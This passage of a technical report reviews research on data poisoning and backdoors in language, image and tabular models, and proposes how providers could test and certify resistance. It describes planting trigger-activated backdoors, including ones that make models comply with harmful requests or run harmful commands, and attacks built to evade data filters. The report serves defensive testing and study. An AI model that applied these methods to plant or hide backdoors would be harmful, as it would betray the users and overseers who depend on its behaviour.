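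Credit and hiring systems often learn from smaller, private datasets, where the people who supply and label the data are a more obvious risk than strangers on the web. A provider may buy records from a data broker or pay crowd workers to label them. Souly and colleagues note that developers of language models often get examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Attackers can also poison data through user feedback, as when spammers mark their own advertisements "not spam".

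Data collected for retraining deserve particular attention because a deployed system keeps gathering them. Alparslan argues that the person best placed to poison a model is someone who records the outcomes of past cases and also submits their own application. The shorter the time between recording and retraining, the less chance the provider has to inspect the new records. When a tabular foundation model reads a live table, the provider has no time to inspect them, and the attacker can delete the false record once the decision is made. Alparslan leaves open whether the Act would treat such a table as training data or input data, and the draft cybersecurity standard is similarly ambiguous.

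### The number of documents, or their share?

Earlier studies of language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. That made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got more text, as is usual, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text, and each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

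The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled output, and the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended training with increases above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, but this difference in share had no clear effect on the result.

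The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found in 161 fine-tuning runs that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. No attack succeeded with fewer than 750.

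One plausible explanation is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't weaken the model's response to it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

A poisoning budget set as a percentage can therefore give misleading results. Suppose a benchmark assumed that the attacker controls 0.001% of the training tokens. At the average document length in Souly and colleagues' experiment, that is about 70 documents for the 600-million-parameter model and about 1,550 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The small model would probably pass and the large one would fail, even though an attacker with 250 documents could plant the backdoor in either. Percentages can also mislead with small datasets. A budget of 0.01% of 2,400 loan records is less than one record, so the test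 would contain no poison. Yet in Alparslan's experiments, a single false record was enough to reverse nearly all the random forest's answers.

A percentage can also look small only because the tester divides by the whole training set instead of the part the attack targets. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a public text collection, with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. But the study's supplement shows that names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, so a tiny share of all the text could be a large share of the text about one drug. In the vehicle experiment, the 48 flipped labels were 0.5% of the training set but, judging by the figures in that experiment's paper, affected roughly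 one in six trucks.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), on medical images, gives a formula for this. If an attacker gives poisoned examples the label of a target class, and they make up a share $p$ of the whole dataset, while the class originally made up a share $q$, then the poisoned share of that class is

$$\frac{p}{q+p}.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $q$ at 3%, a quarter of the class is poisoned. The paper treats this share, rather than the absolute count, as what matters for detecting the poison. So the count may better predict whether an attack will work, while the share within the class may better predict whether the provider will notice it. A benchmark could report both, along with the size of the dataset.

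### Where the figure of 250 may not apply

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex ones need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder one by training models to operate a computer and planting a backdoor that made them run a harmful command. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of text. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' figure, it ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of test prompts, and that result comes from a single training run. When the poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, this rate averaged 10.5% with the same trigger and 92.7% with a trigger made of ordinary text. Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of text constant, so their experiment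 cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text, but it does show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

For an attacker who wants to lower a model's overall quality, the share matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with various shares of corrupted tokens, larger than those in most backdoor studies, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. This increase, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

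$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The constants $C$ and $a$ come from fitting the formula to the measurements. Halder and colleagues prove that if training responds smoothly to the poison, $a$ should generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. But the values of $a$ they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. To explain this, they built a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information and $a$ can be below 1. If $a$ were 0.5, a tenth of the poison would still do about a third of the damage. A provider therefore could not safely infer the effect of 1% poison from a test with 10%.

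Evidence for a fixed count is also more limited outside language models. Alparslan's results on spreadsheet-like data suggest a fixed count for random forests, but he did not vary the amount of clean data separately, and no model used more than 2,400 records. A bank with 2 million records may get different results, particularly if many genuine borrowers resemble the applicant. On the credit dataset, even five false records had little effect on logistic regression.

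The amount of poisoned data needed can also vary by task. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes a backdoor that worked almost every time on film reviews when 1% to 2% of the training examples were poisoned. On a hate-speech dataset, it worked only about 60% of the time even when 10% were poisoned. Because these amounts are percentages, differences in dataset size could explain some of the gap.

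Training after the poisoning can weaken its effect, but the evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly faded, and how fast depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Graf and colleagues used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a competitor, for example Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% poison, both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion) preferred the attacker's choice more often, by about 19 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, the effect shrank to 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest.

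Hu and colleagues found the opposite relationship with model size. After three stages of clean training, their backdoor with the ordinary-text trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion model, and 92.7% for the 4-billion model. A backdoor may last longer than a general preference because clean training rarely includes the trigger, but the two studies also used different poison and training recipes, so comparing them does not establish the cause.

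For a credit-scoring model, how the provider retrains it may matter more than the model's size. Removing the false records and training a new model from scratch eliminates their influence, but some may remain if the provider only updates the old model with new, clean records.

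## How can resistance to poisoning be tested?

The amount of poisoned data an attack needs varies so much that a provider cannot infer its own system's resistance from someone else's results. The provider has to poison a copy of its training data, retrain the model and measure the damage. The draft cybersecurity standard has only a short clause on such tests, which probably leaves most of their design to the provider.

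### A test step by step

Take again the credit-scoring model that a bank retrains every quarter on brokers' records. A test for backdoors could run as follows.

1. The tester describes the attacker: what they want, what they know and how much data they control. Here, a dishonest broker wants the model to approve anyone who states a certain rare combination of job title and loan purpose, which serves as the trigger. The broker knows what type of model the bank uses and can add 100 records.
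2. The tester adds 100 invented records with the trigger and the label "repaid" to a copy of the training data.
3. The tester trains a new model on this copy, with the bank's usual code, settings and data filters.
4. The tester runs the new model on two sets of held-back records: ordinary ones, and past defaulters with the trigger added.
5. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 with other poison budgets, new invented records and new random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training.
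6. The tester trains further models on clean data and runs them on the same two sets.

The ordinary records give the clean accuracy. For a model $f$ and $n$ test cases $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, it is

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the attack success rate, the tester takes $m$ cases for which the attacker's preferred answer $t$ is wrong and adds the trigger to each, written $\tau(x_j)$:

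$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[f(\tau(x_j))=t].$$

An attacker who wants a wrong answer on one credit application needs no trigger, and the success rate is the share of retrained models that give that wrong answer. If the attacker just wants more mistakes, the tester measures the fall in accuracy on clean data, or in a more informative metric such as the share of defaulters the model identifies.

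Step 6 is necessary because even a clean model makes some of the mistakes the attacker wants. If clean models approve 20% of the defaulters with the trigger and poisoned models approve 30%, the poison accounts for only 10 percentage points.

A low attack success rate means little if clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, is also low. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) tested defences on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, one defence held the average attack success rate at 0%, but clean accuracy was 3.5%, so the model was almost useless.

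Combining the two metrics can hide this problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, score a defence by how far it lowers the attack success rate ($\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$) and the clean accuracy ($\Delta_{\text{CA}}$):

$$\text{defence effectiveness rate}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{CA}})+1}{2}.$$

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 60% and leaves clean accuracy alone scores 0.7. A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, but also cuts clean accuracy from 90% to 50%, scores 0.8. It gets the highest score of the three, though no bank would use a model that is wrong half the time. It's better to report attack success rate and clean accuracy separately.

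The attacker's assumed knowledge can matter as much as the budget. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested an attack that succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the network on which the victim's model was built, but only 8.5% when the attacker had to prepare the poison on a different network. A bank rarely knows what a broker has found out about its model, so it is safer to assume that the broker knows a lot.

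### Damage at different budgets

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, subtly altered training images to make a model misclassify one chosen test image. They first trained models on clean data and ranked the test images by how consistently those models classified them correctly during training. The table gives attack success rates for pictures of dogs from the top and bottom of that ranking. The budgets allow the attacker to alter between 50 and 500 of the 50,000 training images.

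| Poison budget | Images that clean models got right most consistently | Images that clean models got right least consistently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.75% | 96% | 100% |
| 1% | 96% | 99% |

The two groups of images are 40 points apart at 0.1% but look about equally vulnerable at 1%, so a test at 1% alone would miss the difference. The curve also shows that controlling the data tightly enough to halve the attacker's budget, from 1% to 0.5%, would do almost nothing for the more vulnerable images. Cutting the budget to 0.1% would stop about a third of the attacks on them.

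A defence can also fail against a small share of poisoned data but work against a larger one. In the BackdoorBench experiments, several defences fine-tuned the poisoned model on a small set of clean data. Against these defences, attack success often rose as the share of poisoned data increased, then dropped sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest a reason, based on one attack. With 5% poison, the model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changed it and the backdoor survived. With 10% poison, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it enough to disrupt the backdoor. A provider that tested only at 10% would have thought the defence worked and missed its failure at 5%.

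Averages over targets also hide differences between them. Xu and colleagues also ran 900 attacks on pictures of planes, retraining the model eight times for each, with a poisoning budget of 1%. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. They recommend reporting results for the hardest targets, which is a demanding test of an attack. A provider that wants to know how safe its system is should look at the targets that are easiest to attack. Their ranking could help identify these, although it did not predict vulnerability consistently on a dataset with 200 classes and few images of each.

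### What the benchmark suites found

Some early attacks looked stronger than they were because researchers had tested them in favourable settings. Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated the original tests of two attacks, which succeeded 92% and 88% of the time. They then trained the victim models with a more common optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) and randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as developers usually do. Success fell to 51% and 19%. Changing the size of the dataset while keeping the poisoned share at 1% also changed the results, with no consistent trend. Their standardised benchmark did not produce one overall ranking of the attacks, because the strongest attack in one setting was often weak in another. The bank therefore has to use its real training procedure in step 3, since a simplified one could make the model look safer or more vulnerable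 than it is.

Defences were just as sensitive. BackdoorBench covers 11,492 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, model and budget. Most defences removed backdoors planted by BadNets, a basic attack that puts a visible patch on images. They did worse against Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and much worse on the largest of the four datasets.

The review by Abad and colleagues shows that the usual tests of defences establish little. They surveyed 183 defences and ran about 3,000 experiments on 15 of them. Researchers had tested about 73% of the 183 on MNIST or CIFAR-10, another collection of small images. One defence that did very well on MNIST failed on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, but models defended with it averaged only about 12% accuracy on clean data from CIFAR-100. The experiments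 used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have produced better results. Many defences also lowered accuracy when the data contained no poison.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 language models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model insert a chosen item, such as a country's name, whenever it did one kind of task, such as writing a poem. Across 16 versions of the attack, the average success rate was 39%, but for 11 of the 12 models the most effective version exceeded 70%. A provider that tried only one version could therefore have badly underestimated the risk. Scores on standard ability tests changed by about one point on average.

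In this study, attacks succeeded 43% of the time when Sun and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and 5% of the time when they trained all the parameters. They attribute the gap to full training spreading the poison's influence over more parameters. However, they also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times higher for LoRA. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports an experiment with 72 poisoned models in which the learning rate decided whether the attack succeeded, so the higher learning rate may explain part of the gap.

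The large suites cover images and text. For tabular data, which most credit-scoring models use, the best evidence comes from separate studies. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested backdoor attacks on four types of model, including XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program. Across five datasets, success rates were near 100% in most cases. Two of the four standard defences tested never detected the attack, and the other two failed in over three-quarters of cases.

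Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, varied the poisoning budget in seven steps from 0% to 20%, with five runs at each. With ten poisoned records out of 2,000, the attack succeeded on average 96% of the time against TabPFN-2.5 and almost 100% against TabICL. The data came from network security, and the trigger in the main version was a set of values ten standard deviations above the mean, which a simple range check would catch. The backdoor experiment included XGBoost only as a control trained on clean data, so its results there are not evidence of resistance. The results in *CatBack* suggest that XGBoost has little resistance.

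Attackers can exploit public benchmarks. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built poisoned training data that planted a backdoor in a model and also raised its benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use the data. Scores rose in all 30 configurations, and the backdoors worked at least 82% of the time with poisoning budgets of 2% to 10%. Any body that publishes a benchmark for the AI Act would have to protect the benchmark's data, and providers should be suspicious of unvetted data that improves their scores.

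### Attackers who know the defence

A provider's data filters are part of the system, so a realistic attacker will try to get past them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They tested five filters that remove unusual records before training. One removed records far from the average of their class, and another those far from their five nearest neighbours. These filters stopped every existing attack that the researchers tried.

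Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade the filters. To get past the nearest-neighbour filter, they put false records close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. To get past the filter based on averages, they calculated which records would do the most damage while staying within the permitted distance. With 3% poison, the error rate of a spam filter rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The attacker in these tests knew the training procedure, the clean data and the test data, which is more than most real attackers would. But a provider that had tested only with the older attacks would have concluded that its filters were sufficient.

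An adaptive attack is one designed around a particular defence. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the defences they surveyed had been tested against one. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict a number, such as the expected loss on a loan, and considers attackers who accept doing less damage in return for a lower risk of detection. Existing defences worked poorly against these attacks. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes similar weaknesses in methods that look for a backdoor by checking individual inputs.

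Defences can also fail on language models. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests an attack that makes such models mention a chosen entity, and finds that the poisoning can survive defences that work on the training data. Some of these defences filtered the data and, in the setting most favourable to the defender, had full information about the attack's method and target. Another used a different language model to rewrite every training answer.

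*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a defence that relies on models learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and tests it against an attacker who deliberately slows that learning. The defence cut the attack success rate from 99.99% to 0% and raised accuracy on clean data. But the defence's developers also chose the attack, and this test used only one dataset of small images. The filters that Koh and colleagues broke had also looked effective until someone set out to beat them, so a provider should have the adaptive attack designed by people who did not build the defence.

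Filtering is still worthwhile because it stops off-the-shelf attacks, forces an attacker to do more work and removes some accidental errors. It may also remove records of genuine but unusual borrowers, so the training data for the clean models in step 6 should go through the same filters. *Phantom Transfer* includes a useful control, a "defence" that deletes 10% of the data at random, and a filter that does no better than this is not finding the poison.

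Provenance checks record where data came from and whether anyone has changed them since. They can catch a file that someone altered after the bank received it, but not a false record from an authorised broker. They can also limit the poison budget, the number of poisoned records an attacker can insert. A bank that accepts at most 100 records from each broker per quarter, and logs who sent them, has a reason to test with 100 poisoned records, and with a few multiples of that in case brokers collude.

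### How many retrainings are enough?

The same attack can work in one training run and fail in the next. Abad and colleagues repeated one attack ten times against each of several defences. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. A real attack would poison a training run that nobody has tested, so the provider needs to know how often the attack succeeds when the model is retrained.

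It first has to define success for a single run. *Localize-and-Detect* counts an attack as successful if its success rate reaches 60%, and the researchers also fixed the experiment's overall criterion before any results came in, much as Article 9(8) requires. If $p$ is the probability that a retraining produces a successful attack, the chance of seeing none in $R$ independent retrainings is $(1-p)^R$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

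$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/R}.$$

If an attack fails in all 20 retrainings, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is $1-0.05^{1/20}$, or about 14%. The attack could still work in about one retraining out of seven.

| Retrainings with no successful attack | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One successful attack in 20 retrainings would raise the bound to about 22%. These figures apply only to the attack and budget tested, and a better-designed attack could succeed much more often.

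Testing one retrained model on thousands of inputs is no substitute for retraining it more times, because all the inputs test the same training run. Suppose poisoning produces a working backdoor in half of all runs. A tester who trains one model and tries 10,000 triggered inputs might find that none of them works and report with great confidence that the success rate is close to zero, even though the next retraining has a 50% chance of producing a working backdoor.

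More generally, let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the success rate between retrained models, and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between inputs within a model. With $R$ models and $m$ inputs for each, the standard error of the average success rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Rm}}.$$

If $\sigma_b$ is 20 percentage points and $\sigma_w$ is 50, testing five models on 1,000 inputs each gives a standard error of 9.0 points. Increasing the inputs to 10,000 per model reduces it only to 8.9, while testing 20 models on 1,000 inputs each halves it to 4.5.

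Accuracy can vary between runs by much more than the choice of test records would explain. When Nassiri and colleagues flipped labels at a budget of 20%, TabICL's accuracy averaged 88% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Chance differences between samples of 1,000 test records would account for only about one point of that deviation. Sun and colleagues report standard errors from three rounds of text generation with the same trained model, so these errors leave out variation between training runs. For three of the 12 models, they also repeated the experiment with three different data samples, and the standard deviation stayed below 7 points.

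The retrainings also need to vary which records are poisoned. Using new random seeds with the same 100 false records shows how much training varies, but not what would happen if the attacker had chosen other records. The BackdoorBench experiments found that this choice matters most when the attacker poisons few records.

### Cost and smaller stand-ins

A provider that tests three attacks at five budgets, with 59 retrainings for each combination and 59 clean models for comparison, needs 944 training runs. For a credit-scoring model that trains in a minute, that is less than 16 hours of computing. Each LoRA run by Sun and colleagues took about half an hour on one high-end graphics processor, so the same plan would take 472 processor-hours, which many companies could afford. To save money, a provider could run a few retrainings at every budget to find where the damage begins, then run the full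 59 only at budgets near that point.

The computing time needed for testing rises quickly with larger models and slower defences. The experiments by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing time, and some defences did not finish within ten hours. Almost no one could train a large language model from scratch 59 times.

A provider in that position can attack a smaller model of the same kind, but the evidence on whether the results carry over to the larger model is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested, which supports testing on smaller models, at least for simple backdoors. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models are more vulnerable on average, although the Gemma-2 family probably shows the opposite trend. In *PoisonBench* (2024), attack success ranged from under 1% to 81%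 across models, and larger models were more vulnerable in one family and less vulnerable in another.

Sun and colleagues found no consistent effect of size across their 12 models, but results within a family differed enough to mislead a tester. The average success rate was 30% for the smallest Qwen-2 model, with 3 billion parameters, and 52% for the one with 14 billion. A provider that tested the smaller model in place of the larger one would have underestimated the risk by 22 percentage points.

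A successful attack on a smaller stand-in model is therefore good reason to tighten control of the data, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the full model is safe. The evidence is stronger if the provider tests stand-ins of several sizes from the same family, trains them in the same way as the full model, and finds that vulnerability does not rise with size. Even then, the provider has to extrapolate beyond the largest stand-in. Providers that build on another company's model often cannot retrain it, so they can run this kind of test only on the training they do themselves.

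## Can the damage from poisoning be bounded by proof?

A poisoning test only shows that the attacks the provider tried did not work, however many times the model is retrained. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated poison budget can change the model's answer in a given case. The provider still has to assume how much data the attacker controls, but not how the attacker will use it.

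Proofs that limit the damage from poisoning are harder than those in ISO/IEC 24029-2, which concern a network that has finished training. Each set of poisoned data could produce a different model, and there are too many sets to check individually. For example, there are more than $10^{33}$ ways to choose ten labels to flip out of 10,000. Researchers avoid checking each set either by building the system so that each record has limited influence, or by calculating bounds on the range of models that training could produce.

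### Splitting the data and letting models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the defence that much later work builds on. For a credit-scoring system, it works as follows.

1. The bank splits its records into $k$ parts by a fixed rule. The rule may use only the record itself, for example a number calculated from its contents, so that adding or removing one record never moves another.
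2. The bank trains one model on each part. It fixes the order of the records and the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. For each applicant, all $k$ models vote and the answer with the most votes wins. The bank numbers the possible answers in advance, and a tie goes to the lower number.

An inserted or deleted record changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If answer $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, it therefore survives any combination of up to

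$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbf{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions and deletions. The brackets mean rounding down, and $\mathbf{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival answer $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 models vote on an application: 140 to approve it, 90 to refuse it and 20 to refer it to a human. Approval leads refusal by 50 votes, and 25 insertions or deletions could at worst make the vote 115 to 115. Ties go to the class with the lower number. If that class is approval, the decision holds against up to 25 changes. If it is refusal, the decision holds against only 24.

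Altering an existing record counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. A budget of 25 therefore covers only 12 altered records. Levine and Feizi also describe a variant for attackers who can only flip labels. It assigns records to parts without using their labels, so each flip affects one vote and a budget of 25 covers 25 flips.

The bank does not need clean data to calculate the certificate, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. If up to 25 of its records are already false, the 140 votes prove that the bank would have reached the same answer without them. This also helps against backdoors, because if an application that contains a trigger wins approval by the same margin, a system trained without the false records would have approved it too. This protection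 requires that the trigger does not already fool a system trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

The proof fails if the models share anything that depends on all the records. For example, many developers rescale each income by the average income in the whole dataset. One false record would change that average and could affect all 250 models. Levine and Feizi had to correct such a step in earlier code that they used.

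### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy at a budget $r$ is the share of test cases that the system answers correctly and for which the proof covers at least $r$ changes:

$$\text{certified accuracy}(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ \rho(x_i)\ge r\right],$$

where $g(x_i)$ is the result of the vote on test case $x_i$ and $y_i$ is the correct answer. At a budget of zero, this is ordinary accuracy. The measure lets the attacker spend the whole budget afresh on each test case, so an attacker who can poison the data only once will usually do less damage.

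The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST (60,000 training images) and CIFAR-10 (50,000). These results were the first guarantees of this kind against attackers who can insert or delete any record.

| Dataset | Models voting | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Budget at which certified accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
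| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

With $k$ models, the certified budget can never exceed $k/2$, so a large budget requires many models, each trained on less data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each learns from about 50 images, and the vote is wrong more often than right. Even the 50-model version loses a lot of accuracy, since ordinary networks get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 right. Splitting the data works much better on MNIST because digits are easy enough to learn from a few examples.

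In return, the method guarantees little against altered images. Altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so a guarantee against nine insertions or deletions covers only four altered images. The smallest attack that Xu and colleagues tested altered 50 out of 50,000. The guarantee against label flips is much stronger. With 1,000 models voting, accuracy was 89%, and the guarantee held for half the test images against up to 392 flips. Levine and Feizi divided only the labels among the models, so every model could learn the general features of images from the whole dataset. The label-flip guarantee therefore holds only if the attacker cannot change the images.

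This drawback may be partly unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, then a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones, whatever the defence. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible result, as long as the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. Researchers have improved the method since 2020, for example by using each record to train several models, as in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). But the conjecture suggests that a hard task with little data will never have a large certified budget.

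### Bounding the training itself

A bank that adopts voting has to replace its model with hundreds of others. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify a single model instead. Their method applies to gradient training, in which the algorithm takes a batch of $b$ records and calculates for each one a gradient $g_i$, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ by the average:

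$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\alpha}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}g_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter alongside its normal value. At each step, it assumes that up to $n$ records in the batch are as harmful as possible and widens the limits to include every result they could cause. If the attacker can insert any record at all, the training must also cap the size of each gradient, since otherwise one record could move the parameters without limit. After the last step, an answer is certified if every combination of parameters within the limits gives that answer.

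In a model with one parameter, batches of 100 records, a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients capped between −1 and 1, a poisoned record can change its gradient by at most 2. Two poisoned records in a batch can therefore change the average gradient by at most 0.04. This widens the limits on the parameter by up to 0.004 on each side at every step, or 0.4 after 100 steps. The limits can also widen because the gradients of the honest records depend on the parameter, whose exact value is now uncertain.

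This widening is the method's main weakness. The calculation allows for the worst possible damage to every parameter at once, which no real set of poisoned records could cause. To get useful limits, developers often have to use larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal. The guarantees are also weaker for larger networks and for tasks with more than two classes.

The method did better when Sosnin and colleagues trained only the last layers of a network. They took a network that could tell healthy from diseased retinas but had not been trained on a particular condition, and trained it further on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that condition. The resulting network was guaranteed to be more accurate than the original as long as no more than about 600 scans in each batch had false labels. On MNIST, their certificates were never stronger than those from voting, but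 the method usually took less than twice as long as normal training, whereas Levine and Feizi's 3,000 MNIST models would take 13.5 hours to train one after another.

Tighter limits take far more computing. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to calculate the limits for a ten-parameter model trained on 128 points, with one flipped label. The fast method took 2.2 seconds, and the gaps between its lower and upper limits added up to 340. An exact calculation reduced that total to 15 but took 54 minutes.

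### The strongest results of 2026

The voting certificate assumes that one false record is enough to change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the current winner. An attacker has to change four votes, so the ordinary certificate guarantees the answer against up to three flips. If it takes 20 flips to change each model's vote, the attacker needs 80, and the answer survives up to 79.

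With this method, ten models on CIFAR-10 withstood a median of 219 label flips, while 1,000 models of the same type withstood 173. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models, which were of another type, had already reached a median of 392. A single model trained on all the data still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. In several comparisons, the single model had much higher certified accuracy than the vote, so splitting the data can waste robustness that a model already has. These certificates cover only label flips, and they are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks they are approximations that improve with width.

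Ghitu and Wicker extended voting to language models. They split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples (0.5% of the data) to make the system call a different tool. This number is almost the maximum possible with 500 models. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. However, unless the models ran in parallel, each request took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

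All 500 copies started from the same pre-trained model, and the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. If an attacker had planted a backdoor during pre-training, as Souly and colleagues did with 250 documents, every copy could have inherited it. To certify the pre-training data as well, a developer would have to train hundreds of language models from scratch on separate data, which almost no one could afford.

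In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attack, the training and the test as one optimisation problem. Solving it finds the most damaging attack and proves that none is worse. They did this for linear models with 80 to 320 training records. On a set of 100 points, the solver found and proved the worst case within an hour only for up to five flipped labels. With more flipped labels, it still gave a valid but looser guarantee. Faster methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% on any of these small datasets.

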